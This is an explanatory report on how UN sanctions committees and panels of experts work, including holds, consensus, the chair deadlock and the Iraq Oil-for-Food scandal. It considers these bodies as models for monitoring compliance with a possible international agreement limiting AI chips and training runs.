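# UN sanctions committees and panels of experts as models for monitoring compliance with AI agreements

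## What UN sanctions bodies do and what an AI agreement would need monitored

United Nations sanctions are restrictions that the UN Security Council places on a country, armed group, company or person to keep or restore peace. Most are arms embargoes, asset freezes or travel bans. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), each of which can veto a resolution, and ten members elected for two-year terms. For each set of sanctions, the Council creates a sanctions committee of all fifteen members that decides by consensus. In most cases it also creates a panel of experts, a small group of independent specialists whom the UN hires on short contracts to investigate and report on breaches.

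Anyone policing an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would have to find out who holds a controlled item and what they do with it, in countries that may prefer not to tell. No such agreement exists yet, but UN sanctions bodies have worked on much the same practical problem since 1968.

### From a resolution to a report

The legal force of UN sanctions comes entirely from the Security Council. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and Chapter VII gives the Council its powers to deal with threats to peace. A 2026 Council resolution on the Central African Republic shows the usual form. It determines that armed groups in the country threaten regional peace, invokes Chapter VII, and then "decides" to extend the sanctions until 31 July 2027 and the panel until 31 August. Such a decision binds all 193 member states, including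 those that had no vote. The British foreign ministry's foreword to LeBrun and Rigual's *Monitoring UN Arms Embargoes* (2016) attributes part of the power of UN sanctions to this reach, since sanctions imposed by a single government or a regional body do not bind everyone. Companies and banks are bound only indirectly. Each state has to write the resolution into its own law, and a firm that ships embargoed rifles breaks that law.

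*A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor, 2024) traces both committees and panels to Article 29 of the Charter, which lets the Council set up whatever subsidiary organs it needs. A committee oversees embargoes and asset freezes, considers requests for exemptions and reviews the panel's reports (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). It also keeps the list of sanctioned people and firms. Its decisions on that list bind states, because the parent resolution obliges them to freeze the assets of anyone the committee names. Because the committee decides by consensus, one member can block a listing or place a hold on it (suspend it, often without giving reasons).

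The panel has no binding authority. Its members are consultants, not UN staff, and most work from home, according to a United Nations fact sheet (2023). LeBrun and Rigual put the average panel at about five members. They collect information on how states apply the sanctions, look into alleged violations, suggest names for the sanctions list and recommend improvements. The Council tends to use softer language when it asks states to help the panel than when it imposes sanctions. When it renewed the measures on the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026, it "called on" states to give the experts safe access to people, documents and sites, according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2825 (2026), Security Council Extends Sanctions Regime* (2026). Lawyers generally read "decides" as an order and "calls on" as a request, though they argue over particular cases.

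A panel's report then goes to the committee or to the Council, and most reports become public. Its findings have no legal effect until the committee lists a name, the Council changes the rules, or a state seizes a cargo, prosecutes a broker or cancels a licence in response.

This last step seems to be the weakest. LeBrun and Rigual interviewed 17 former and serving experts, who rated member states' responses to actionable findings lowest, below budgets, colleagues' skills and support from the UN Secretariat. The ranking deserves some caution because the sample covered five of the eleven panels then monitoring arms embargoes, and experts have an interest in believing that others let them down. The experts also pointed to results that never appear in published reports, such as quiet work with prosecutors and police during an investigation.

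### Where panels came from

The Security Council created its first sanctions committee in 1968, for Rhodesia, where a white minority government had declared independence three years earlier. The committee was to examine the Secretary-General's reports on the sanctions and ask states about trade that might evade them. This committee and the ones that followed were made up of diplomats in New York. According to Kapoor, they struggled to tell from there whether anyone was complying.

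The Council first used outside investigators for the Rwandan arms embargo, which states had hardly enforced. In 1995, the year after the genocide in Rwanda, it set up an international commission of inquiry to look closely into breaches of the embargo, and recommended that the commission consist of "five to ten impartial and internationally respected persons".

Later panels copied a pattern set in Angola, where the rebel movement UNITA was fighting the government despite UN sanctions and paying for the war largely with diamonds. In May 1999 Robert Fowler, the Canadian ambassador who chaired the Angola committee, proposed to the Council two six-month expert panels to trace UNITA's arms, oil, diamonds and money. The Council agreed, and later merged the two into one panel that included some veterans of the Rwandan inquiry. Its report of March 2000 was unusually blunt for a UN document, naming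 private companies and sitting heads of state as sanctions breakers. Panels for Sierra Leone, Liberia and Somalia soon followed, along with a monitoring body for the sanctions on Al-Qaida and the Taliban.

Fowler's proposal changed what the monitoring examined as well as its tone. The Rhodesia committee had asked governments what they knew, whereas the Angola experts traced the goods and money themselves and treated a government's answer as one piece of evidence among several.

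### How many there are in late 2026

Kapoor counted fourteen sanctions committees and nine expert panels in June 2024. The panels served ten of the committees, because one monitoring team covers both the Taliban committee and the committee on Islamic State and Al-Qaida. The UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA), whose staff recruit and support the experts, gives the same figures in *The Changing Face of UN Sanctions*, apparently written in 2025.

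As of late 2026, the Security Council has either fourteen or fifteen sanctions committees, because its members disagree about whether the Iran committee exists. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, the procedure in resolution 2231 by which earlier UN sanctions on Iran return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, a press summary of a March 2026 meeting, dates the return of the sanctions to 27 September 2025. Most Council members hold that the Iran committee returned with them, while China and Russia say that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025 and that there is no Iran committee. The dispute makes little difference to the amount of work done. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*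 reported in September 2026 that the committee had not met in the year since its return.

Its panel never got any members. China and Russia rejected the eight candidates whom the UN Secretariat proposed in April, and on 17 September they vetoed a one-year extension of the panel, which had eleven votes in favour, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Britain's ambassador replied that the sanctions still bound every member state, which is correct on the British view of snapback. Sanctions in general can remain binding after the panel monitoring them ends. North Korea has been under sanctions with a committee but no UN panel since 2024.

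There still appear to be nine working panels, none of them permanent. The Council renewed the Haiti panel for thirteen months from 14 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews Haiti sanctions regime* (2026). It extended the Sudan panel only until 11 January 2027 while members negotiate, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council approves another technical rollover of Sudan sanctions* (2026). In both cases, as in the two African renewals already mentioned, the panel's mandate ends a month after the sanctions expire, presumably so that experts are still in post when the Council votes on the next renewal.

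The committees had no chairs for most of 2026. All fifteen Council members must agree on the list of chairs, and a dispute over Iran blocked it. The *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, calls this the longest such gap since recording of the appointments began in 1979. Whichever state held the Council's monthly presidency handled urgent business. Seven committees met informally between March and June to discuss their panels' reports, but they could not hear from the experts between reports.

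### Licensing, investigating and publishing

These bodies have done three different jobs over the years, and an AI agreement might want one of them without the others.

Sanctions committees sometimes approve trade before the goods move. The Iraq committee did this in the 1990s for a large part of Iraq's imports, and committees still do it on a small scale when they rule on exemptions. This is office work that depends on honest paperwork and quick replies. Panels of experts investigate breaches, usually after a shipment has left or been opened, and they need access and time. They also publish reports, which can hurt a firm even if no state prosecutes it, because banks, insurers and customers read them. The evidence in these reports has to withstand angry objections from governments.

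The three can conflict. An exporter that expects to be named publicly may be less candid on a licence application, and a state that shares intelligence with an investigator may not want any of it published.

### Chips, training runs and thresholds

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Developers produce it through a training run, in which computers process large amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the parameters a little at a time until the model predicts the data well. The largest runs take weeks or months and use many thousands of AI chips (processors built for this kind of computation) connected in data centres.

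Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a common rule of thumb for language models puts the total at

total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022, can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and might sustain 40 per cent of that in practice. Ten thousand of them would finish the run in about seventeen days. Newer chips are faster.

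A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act gives the developer of such a model extra duties but does not forbid the training. The imaginary cluster of ten thousand chips would reach that threshold in 29 days. Such a threshold is useful because people can calculate a training run's total computation before it begins. Its weakness is that it measures computation rather than what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

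An international agreement could restrict who gets AI chips or what their owners do with them. A rule about who gets chips would resemble an arms embargo. Monitors would want to know how many chips the factories make, who buys them, where they end up, and whether the end user (the person or body that finally has them) is the one named on the invoice. Because chips are physical goods with makers, serial numbers and freight bills, much of what panels have learned from tracing rifles and missile parts should apply to them.

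Purchase records cannot show whether a data centre is following a rule about how chips are used, because the same chips can train a new model one month and run an existing one for customers the next. Monitors would need to check what happens inside the data centre, through visits, records of the computation, or technical devices that researchers have proposed but no agreement has yet adopted. The monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme is a rough parallel. UN experts investigated who was buying parts for the programme, while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency went to the plants to check what the centrifuges were doing.

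A panel's reports could also come too late. Xinhua reports that the Haiti panel must give the Council an interim report by 28 March 2027 and a final one by 1 September. That schedule is typical for a panel, and a 29-day training run could begin and end between the two reports. By the time the final report came out, the model would already exist, and its owner could copy the files to another country in an afternoon.

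### What states have agreed on AI so far

No treaty yet limits who may own AI chips or how much computation may go into a model. Some governments, above all the United States, control chip exports under their own laws, but those laws bind only those within each country's legal reach. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty open for signature since September 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit chips or training.

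Otherwise, states have set up forums for discussion. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The scientific panel assesses evidence about AI and, unlike a sanctions panel, has no breaches to investigate. The United States and China have a bilateral dialogue on AI, which commits neither to a limit.

The Security Council has made little progress on AI. It held a high-level debate on the subject in September 2025, and on 31 December four of its members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement on AI and international security. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that the statement takes no position on how to govern AI, and attributes its careful wording to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing it. Security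 Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) found the Council's engagement with new technologies "limited, fragmented, and politically contested", with the sharpest divisions among the permanent members. The paper's main proposal is an informal expert group to keep the subject before the Council, rather than a panel with a mandate to look for violations.

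The veto is a deeper obstacle to copying the UN model. The Security Council can impose sanctions without the target's consent because its decisions bind even states that object. But the United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, both hold vetoes, so the Council could never impose limits on either of them against its will. Limits on both would require an agreement that both accepted. A treaty would replace the resolution, and its parties would replace the committee. Those parties would have to decide what the monitors may see and whether anyone must act on what they find.

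## How sanctions committees decide

Sanctions committees do not vote. They don't need to meet often because they handle most business in writing. Kazuyuki Yamazaki, the Japanese ambassador who chaired the Libya committee, told the UN Security Council in late 2024 that written notes went out almost every working day, according to the Council's record of the meeting.

### One proposal from start to finish

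Each committee writes guidelines for its own work, and these need consensus too. The Council created the North Korea committee in October 2006, but the committee did not adopt its guidelines until 20 June 2007 (UN 2007). According to a UN press summary, the United States had wanted the guidelines by the end of January and had argued that the committee could act without them.

The Libya sanctions committee decides listing requests under a no-objection procedure with a published deadline. A state that wants to add a shipping company to the sanctions list writes to the chair with the company's name, address, subsidiaries, fronts, managers and tax number, and explains why it should be listed. The chair circulates the request to all fifteen members, who have five working days to decide under the UN instructions for listing requests. If no member objects by the deadline, the company goes on the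 list, so even a member that never read the request counts as agreeing.

An objection blocks a proposal unless the proposing state changes the objector's mind or returns with better evidence. A member can instead place a hold, which only suspends the proposal. It may do so because its government has not sent instructions, or because it wants to block the proposal without having to defend doing so, and other members often cannot tell which. The committee updates the proposing state, and the proposal stays pending until the member lifts its hold or turns it into an objection. In the committee on Islamic State and Al-Qaida, a hold also lapses when the member that placed it leaves the Security Council.

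When members disagree, the chair can do little except talk to people. This was already true of the committee that ran the 1990s sanctions on Libya. The UN Security Council's *New Consolidated Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* left the committee's chairman to "undertake consultations as he deems appropriate" in such cases.

Whether one state can block an arms shipment depends a good deal on whether the resolution requires the committee's approval or only notice. Certain arms transfers to Libya need approval, and one member can stop those. For others, the sending state only has to notify the committee, and the transfer can go ahead if the committee takes no negative decision within five working days, according to the UN page on arms embargo exemptions. Read literally, this rule would require all fifteen members to agree to a negative decision, because the committee decides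 by consensus.

### Fifteen vetoes instead of five

A Security Council decision on sanctions needs nine votes in favor and no permanent member voting against. An elected member can therefore be outvoted in the Council, but it can block a proposal in a sanctions committee on its own.

A made-up example shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose that each member independently objects to 5 per cent of proposals. The chance that all fifteen accept any one proposal is then

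0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46,

so about 46 per cent pass. If only the five permanent members could object, the figure would be 77 per cent. With thirty members, a plausible size for the governing body of an AI treaty, it would fall to 21 per cent. Real objections are not independent, since allies tend to object to the same things and much routine casework offends nobody. If all fifteen members objected to exactly the same 5 per cent of proposals, the other 95 per cent would pass. Still, a committee can get very little done without any member being especially obstructive.

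When a committee member blocks a listing, the Council can add the name itself by resolution. This can overcome an elected member's objection, but a permanent member can veto the resolution. The Council rarely passes a resolution to list a single name, so an elected member's objection often stands.

A single committee member can block the listing of a person or firm and, under most sanctions regimes, the removal of a name from the list. It can refuse an exemption, such as permission to spend frozen money or import equipment. In the 1990s, holds in the Iraq committee stalled contracts worth billions of dollars. A member can also stop the appointment of experts, as China and Russia did with the Iran panel, or delay the publication of a panel's report, which usually goes through its own written no-objection round. It can also prevent the committee from acting on a panel's recommendations, such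 as a proposal to write to a state that ignored the panel's questions. Blocking a letter like this probably carries the least political risk for a member, because outsiders seldom learn that the committee considered sending one. Kapoor counts both undue interference by states and the neglect of recommendations among the main problems panels face.

The best-known blocked listing concerned Masood Azhar, the founder of Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan that had been on the UN list since 2001. India asked the committee to add him in early 2016, after an attack on one of its air bases. China, a close ally of Pakistan, placed a hold at the end of March, extended it in October and turned it into an objection in December. Indian officials said the other fourteen members had all supported the listing. China also blocked an attempt by the United States to list him in 2017. In March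 2019 China placed another hold, shortly after the group claimed a bombing that killed forty Indian paramilitary police. China dropped this hold on 1 May, and the committee listed Azhar the same day, more than three years after India's request.

### Two years of missing chairs

The Council's fifteen members must also agree on who chairs the committees. A chair presides at meetings, signs letters, briefs the Council and makes decisions about the experts' reports. The permanent members mostly leave this role to the elected members. The Council treats each year's list of chairs as a package, so a dispute over one committee leaves every committee without a chair.

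In 2025, negotiations over who would chair the Council's committees lasted until 29 May. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website on the Council's working methods, attributes the delay partly to the five incoming members, several of which wanted to chair the same bodies. Permanent members then disputed parts of the list, according to Security Council Report's *May 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The appointments, published in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2025), ran only to 31 December, so the chairs had seven months in post before the process began again.

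The 2026 dispute began when the United States opposed Colombia's bid to chair the Haiti committee, apparently because of bad relations between the two presidents. Colombia withdrew the bid in December 2025. China and Russia then refused to approve any list that included an Iran committee, and the Western members refused to leave it out. Colombia proposed that the members settle the Iran chair among themselves, that the Iran committee meet to appoint that person, and that the published list cover only the other bodies. Security Council Report says that most members accepted, including the three Western permanent members, which had opposed treating Iran separately. China and Russia objected because the plan still required the committee to meet.

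In August the ten elected members and the five due to join in 2027 complained publicly about the deadlock. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told Massoud that Russia, with implicit Chinese support, was retaliating for the return of the Iran sanctions. Russia's ambassador blamed Western members for refusing to reconsider sanctions that, in Moscow's view, no longer fit conditions on the ground. The National reported that there were still no chairs in mid-September.

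In 2023 the Council's members had agreed on a fallback. If they could not settle the list of chairs by 1 January, the Council's president would take on the chairs' duties for that month. By informal agreement, each later president has continued to do so. Presidents have processed most exemption and listing requests, so the work with short deadlines has more or less continued. They leave much of the other work undone, partly because they also have the presidency's own duties. Some members also seem to think that if the committees worked normally, there would be no pressure to agree on chairs.

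In 2025 several expert reports, including ones on the Central African Republic and Haiti, stayed unpublished because a member was uncomfortable with the president standing in for the chair. Denmark dropped a briefing on the Sudan committee's work after another elected member expressed reservations. In both years committees could not receive briefings from UN agencies, and many did not brief the wider UN membership on their panels' findings. The working group on children and armed conflict, whose chair is part of the same package, adopted conclusions on only one country report in 2025, leaving a backlog of seven from that year.

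Continuity also suffered. Britain briefed the Council on the North Korea committee in February 2026 and China did so in May. Denmark was likely to give the August briefing, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). A president who has the job for a month deals with urgent matters and then hands over, without getting to know the file or chasing unanswered letters as a chair who serves for a year does.

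Security Council Report has collected several remedies for this. Members that stay on the Council could keep their committees while the others negotiate, or a vice-chair could take over when a chair leaves. The Council could also allocate the posts by alphabetical order, regional rotation or lot. States would dislike losing the choice, and some would get committees they lack the staff or desire to run. But automatic rotation works elsewhere in the Council. The Military Staff Committee, an advisory body of the five permanent members, had a chair throughout the 2025 dispute because the post rotates monthly.

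This is probably the easiest lesson for an AI agreement to adopt. The founding text could set the order in which states chair the committee before anyone knows which cases will come up. It would also need a rule for when the chair must step aside, because the rotation would eventually give the chair to a state whose company was under investigation.

### The case for consensus

Supporters of consensus argue that states carry out decisions they have agreed to. A committee has no police or customs officers, so its decisions work only if governments freeze accounts and stop cargoes. A government that loses a vote may enforce the decision badly or not at all, and if it is a large trading power, its neglect could outweigh everyone else's effort. Consensus also gives some protection against listings that rest on weak evidence or serve one state's foreign policy.

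This argument has some merit, but it covers less than it first appears to. A listing binds 178 states that have no seat on the committee and did not agree to it. States that do have a seat may not comply later with measures they agreed to. Russia voted for the North Korea sanctions, and Western Council members now cite evidence that it receives North Korean arms in breach of them. The poor responses that LeBrun and Rigual's experts complained of came under committees that decided by consensus. Majority decisions might have produced even worse responses, but no committee has used them for long enough to tell.

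### Changing the rules on holds

The Council has tried to put time limits on holds. In resolution 1904 of December 2009, it decided that nothing should stay pending before the committee on Al-Qaida and the Taliban for more than six months except in extraordinary circumstances. The committee's guidelines allow up to three more months. China's first hold on Azhar lasted almost exactly nine months and then became an objection. The limit made China refuse openly instead of delaying, which is some improvement, but Azhar stayed off the list for another two years.

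A nine-month limit would be too long to be useful in many AI cases. The imaginary cluster of ten thousand chips could finish nine of its 29-day runs before the hold expired. A committee on AI would need limits of days or a few weeks. It might also stop further chip deliveries to the firm during a hold, so that the firm's host government would gain nothing by delaying. But a rival could then damage an honest company just by accusing it.

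Asking members to give reasons is a milder reform. In resolution 1989 of 2011, the Council strongly urged, but did not require, members of the Al-Qaida committee to explain why they opposed removing a name from the list. In an AI case, a government protecting one of its own firms would probably cite trade secrets or national security, which other members would find hard to check. Monitors could still respond to a written reason if it was factual, such as a claim that the chips had gone to a university. If the committee published the reasons, outsiders could also see whether a state objected mainly in cases involving its own companies.

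No UN sanctions committee lists names by majority vote. The closest any comes is a rule for removing names from the Islamic State and Al-Qaida list. A listed person can apply to an independent Ombudsperson, and if she recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it on. A member that disagrees can ask to refer the question to the Security Council, but it can no longer keep the person on the list just by objecting in the committee.

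An AI agreement could similarly reverse the default for its monitors' reports, making them public unless most parties voted to withhold them. This seems the most promising of the changes, because publication requires nothing from the host government. Parties could still argue about procedure, however. Snapback also reverses the default, and China and Russia denied that anyone had validly triggered it.

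The parties could instead bar a state from voting on its own firms. The UN Charter similarly requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Council votes on settling it peacefully, but Council members have mostly ignored this rule. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept such a rule for its largest AI companies. They might accept a right to object within a short deadline, with the other parties making the final decision. The Libya sanctions set a deadline of this kind for one class of payments from frozen accounts. The Libyan authorities have five working days to object, according to the UN's *Assets Freeze* page, although Libya has no guaranteed seat on the committee.

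How much a majority decision could achieve against a host state's wishes depends on who has to carry it out. If the parties voted to cut off a company's supply of AI chips, the countries that make and export the chips could largely enforce the decision, even if the company's own government objected. But the parties would need that government's cooperation to inspect the company's data centre or stop a training run.

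## Iraq's import licensing and the Oil-for-Food scandal

For most of the period from 1997 to 2003, a UN sanctions committee decided whether Iraq, a country of more than twenty million people, could buy water pumps. The Security Council had banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and had set up the 661 Committee, named after the resolution, to run the embargo. By the mid-1990s the average Iraqi ate about 1,275 calories a day, against a standard requirement of 2,100, according to GAO's *United Nations* (2006), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress. The Council responded with the Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil again and buy food, medicine and other civilian goods, but required its oil customers to pay into an account that the UN controlled.

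Iraq itself chose those customers and its suppliers. The Council had earlier proposed that UN agents review contracts at Iraq's oil ministry. Iraq refused, and the UN conceded as hunger worsened. The kickbacks that later made the programme notorious depended on this concession.

### One contract, from order to payment

Suppose a European firm agreed in 1998 to sell pumps to an Iraqi ministry. The pumps had to be on a distribution plan, a list of intended purchases that the UN Secretary-General approved for each six-month phase. The firm and the ministry settled the price between themselves. The firm then gave the contract to its government, whose mission in New York sent it to the Office of the Iraq Programme, the part of the UN Secretariat that ran the scheme. Customs specialists there checked the paperwork and the price before circulating the contract to the 661 Committee.

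Under the committee's no-objection procedure, food and medicine went through after two days and other goods after seven, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005). (Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, led this inquiry, which the Secretary-General set up in 2004.)

Once the committee had released the contract, Iraq's central bank asked the French bank that held the UN account to open a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller who produces certain documents. One of these documents was proof that the pumps had reached Iraq. Inspectors hired by the UN issued it at the border after comparing the shipping papers with the approval and looking at 7 to 10 per cent of the goods. The bank then paid the firm.

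The programme had leverage over suppliers that few licensing systems have, because a firm that sent the wrong goods risked not being paid. But its inspectors had no authority over goods that entered Iraq outside the programme. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) described 78 monitors who could not stop or check other shipments using the same crossings.

### When any member could hold almost anything

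The committee screened contracts for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A sufficiently worried reviewer can put almost any industrial equipment in this category. The United States had about 60 staff from several agencies reading the contracts, and it placed about 90 per cent of the holds. One suspect item stopped the whole shipment. From March 2000 the Office of the Iraq Programme could approve goods on agreed civilian lists without the committee, which no longer had to review much of the food and medicine, but the more technical contracts still went to all fifteen members.

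The UN's *Weekly update* (2001) for 5 to 11 May shows how the backlog grew. The committee released 24 contracts worth $42 million and placed holds on 24 others worth $238.4 million, including one electricity contract worth $147.5 million. The new holds covered goods such as locomotives, radio transmitters, generators, and water and sewage pumps. They brought the total on hold to about $3.7 billion, or 17.8 per cent of the value of everything circulated to the committee. Members often said that a contract lacked technical specifications or that the goods had a possible military use.

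Iraq accused the United States and Britain of obstructing humanitarian goods "on the flimsiest of grounds" in its *Letter dated 24 June 2001 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (2001). Iraq wanted the sanctions lifted, so it had reason to exaggerate. But Benon Sevan, who ran the Office of the Iraq Programme, also wrote to the committee's chairman of his "grave concern" when holds neared $5 billion, according to a UN item that CASI, a British campaign against the sanctions, passed on to its members. Sevan's credibility is also questionable, because the Volcker inquiry later concluded that he had secretly obtained Iraqi oil allocations for a small trading company and made nearly $150,000 from them.

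Food and medicine got through, and average intake had risen to about 2,229 calories a day by the end of 2001. The holds did more harm to power, water and transport, where one missing part can leave the rest of a delivery useless. In February 2002 the Office began listing the ten to fifteen most urgent held items in each sector, which it considered essential to keeping critical systems running.

### The Goods Review List

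In May 2002, the Council adopted a Goods Review List of dual-use items through resolution 1409. The list ran to 332 pages, according to MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime*. Members could now put holds only on listed items. Specialists from the International Atomic Energy Agency and UNMOVIC, the UN's weapons inspection body for Iraq, decided whether an application contained any. UNMOVIC's inspectors had not yet been allowed into the country.

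The UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Compendium of Procedures for the Processing of Applications* gives the timetable as the Council revised it in December 2002. The Office had ten working days to register an application, and the specialists had another ten to check it. If they did nothing in that time, the application counted as approved. If they found a listed item, the supplier could argue that they were mistaken, remove or replace the item, or let the committee decide. The unlisted goods in the same order could go ahead in the meantime. The committee also had ten working days, and silence again meant approval, although a member could pause the deadline by asking for more information.

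The specialists also reviewed the old holds, which had reached 2,202 applications worth more than $5.4 billion by late June 2002. By the end of the year they had rechecked 1,860 and found that 969, or 52 per cent, contained nothing on the list, according to the UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003). The Office then approved these applications, which included medicines, laboratory supplies, water-treatment equipment, generators and pumps.

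This is better evidence against the holds than anything Iraq or Sevan wrote. Some of the 969 holds may have been reasonable when members placed them, since suppliers may have sent better specifications later, and the list was a compromise among governments that disagreed about the risks. But a system is blocking far too much if half the goods it blocks turn out not to need the committee's attention.

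Only 4.2 per cent of the applications, old and new, that the specialists had dealt with by December 2002 contained a listed item. By early March 2003 the committee had reviewed 144 contracts with listed items and approved only 31, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Weekly Update* (2003). Members were no readier to agree on these contracts than before, so the reform seems to have worked by leaving them fewer contracts to disagree about.

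The committee still handled requests from outside the Oil-for-Food Programme under the old no-objection procedure, and these give a rough idea of what the reform avoided. In 2002 it dealt with 8,898 such requests, of which it approved 43 per cent, blocked 47 per cent and left the rest on hold. The goods and applicants differed from those in the Programme, so the procedure may not explain the whole gap.

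Some delays continued in another form. In March 2003 the specialists were still waiting for technical information on 1,060 contracts worth almost $3.4 billion. These suppliers at least knew what to send, which suppliers with contracts on hold had not always known. The UN had approved another 2,632 contracts, worth about $5.1 billion, but there was no money to pay for them because Iraq had sold less oil than planned.

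### How the kickbacks and surcharges worked

In August 2000 Iraq's vice president, acting on Saddam Hussein's orders, told all ministries to collect a payment on every import contract. By the end of that year the usual rate was at least 10 per cent.

The firm selling the pumps would hear about the extra charge after winning its bid. If the pumps were worth $1 million, the firm and the ministry would write a contract for $1.1 million, perhaps describing the difference as an "after-sales-service fee". The UN would pay the firm $1.1 million from the account meant for Iraqi civilians, and the firm would return $100,000 to Iraq. It could send the money through a bank account in Jordan or Lebanon or a front company (a firm that hides who is really being paid), or deliver cash to an Iraqi embassy. Many suppliers signed a side letter promising to make this payment. The pumps were real and arrived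 as described, but Iraqi civilians paid more for them because the extra $100,000 came out of their account.

From June 1999, Iraq also made suppliers that shipped through the port of Umm Qasr pay for transport inside the country, a cost that the Iraqi government should have borne.

Iraq did the reverse with oil, trying to set an official price below the market price so that the buyer could pay it part of the difference privately. It asked buyers for 10 cents a barrel in August 2000, raised this to 50 cents in November, and settled on 25 to 30 cents in January 2001. At 30 cents, a two-million-barrel cargo would bring in $600,000. Many established buyers stayed away, and intermediaries took their place. In the first half of 2001, companies registered in Liechtenstein bought more Iraqi oil than Russian companies did. Couriers brought more than $52 million in cash to Iraq's embassy in Moscow,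 and diplomats flew some of it to Baghdad in diplomatic pouches.

The power to block decisions was useful here. From late 2001, the United States and Britain withheld approval of each month's oil price until the end of the month, then accepted only a price that matched the market. Buyers no longer had a safe margin from which to pay Iraq's surcharge, and Iraq dropped it in September 2002. The practice may also have reduced Iraq's exports, which had fallen below one million barrels a day by August 2002, from about 2.1 million in the previous phase. Russia called an urgent committee meeting about the fall, but members could not agree on the reason for it.

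The Independent Inquiry Committee added up the illicit payments in its final report, *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005). Iraq received about $1.8 billion, including $1.55 billion from charges on imported goods and $229 million from oil surcharges. The committee found illicit payments on the contracts of 2,253 of the 3,614 companies that sold goods to Iraq, and of 139 of the 248 that bought oil. It warned that a company might not have known about the payment on its contract, because an agent or a later buyer could have made it.

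Its evidence came largely from Iraqi ministries' careful accounts of what each supplier owed, which the investigators got only because an invasion had removed the government. They also had more than 75 staff and held over 1,100 interviews. An ordinary panel of five consultants investigating a government still in power could not match this.

### Oil that never entered the programme

Iraq earned several times as much from oil it sold outside UN control as it did from kickbacks and surcharges. Volcker put the income from these sales at $11 billion, according to AP's *UN* (2005), while GAO put smuggling during the programme at between $5.7 billion and $8.4 billion.

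Much of this trade was well known. Jordan bought Iraqi oil at a steep discount under a formal agreement, in exchange for up to $300 million of Jordanian goods. Trucks took oil to Turkey, and Syria received up to 200,000 barrels a day by pipeline. The 661 Committee "took note" of sales to Iraq's neighbours and did nothing to stop them. Successive US administrations told Congress each year that they were waiving American penalties on Jordan and Turkey. A naval force intercepted smugglers in the Persian Gulf, but according to the US Defense Department it caught only about a quarter of the smuggled oil.

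This was understandable, because Jordan was an American ally that depended on Iraqi oil, and the committee relied on the same neighbours to keep weapons out of Iraq. Members appear to have decided, without saying so outright, that the arms embargo mattered more than Iraq's illegal revenue. But Iraq could spend that revenue on whatever the embargo was meant to stop, and GAO's 2002 review reported that it did use some to buy unapproved goods.

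### Who was supposed to check the price

The 60 American reviewers checked whether goods could have weapons uses, such as whether a pump could be used in a weapons plant. That check would not reveal a price inflated by 10 per cent, and the United States put few contracts on hold over price alone.

Customs specialists in the Office of the Iraq Programme were responsible for checking contract prices. The inquiry found that the Office lacked clear authority to reject a contract because of its price, and that it had not hired people with the skills to judge prices thoroughly. In their reports to the committee, the specialists seldom did more than note that a price looked high. An official told GAO that the Office had identified specific problems of price or value in about 70 of roughly 30,000 contracts. It approved more than half of those itself, under powers the Council had given it to speed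 up deliveries, which meant that fewer people checked prices.

The border inspectors and the UN's internal auditors might have caught the problem, but they were not asked to. In 1992 the UN had planned a similar scheme, never carried out, under which the Swiss inspection firm Cotecna would have verified prices. When Cotecna took over border inspections in 1999, its contract required it only to "authenticate" goods, a term the UN had invented for the programme. The internal auditors had between two and six people working on the programme, though the inquiry estimated that it needed more than 160 at its height. They did not examine the import contracts for central and southern Iraq, because they believed the committee's approval put those contracts outside their authority.

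### The argument over blame

Those responsible for oversight could each blame someone else for failing to act. The Office of the Iraq Programme held that it reported suspicious prices and that the committee decided what to do about them. The committee's rules required it to investigate only reports of illegal arms trafficking. Any member could block an inquiry, and several had companies that were profiting from the programme. Iraq favoured firms from Russia, France and China because those countries were more sympathetic to lifting sanctions. Russian companies alone bought $19.3 billion of oil, nearly a third of the total. This trade gave the three governments a reason to be lenient with Iraq, although it doesn't prove that they were lenient for that reason. American refiners and motorists also benefited, since 36 per cent of the oil ended up in the United States.

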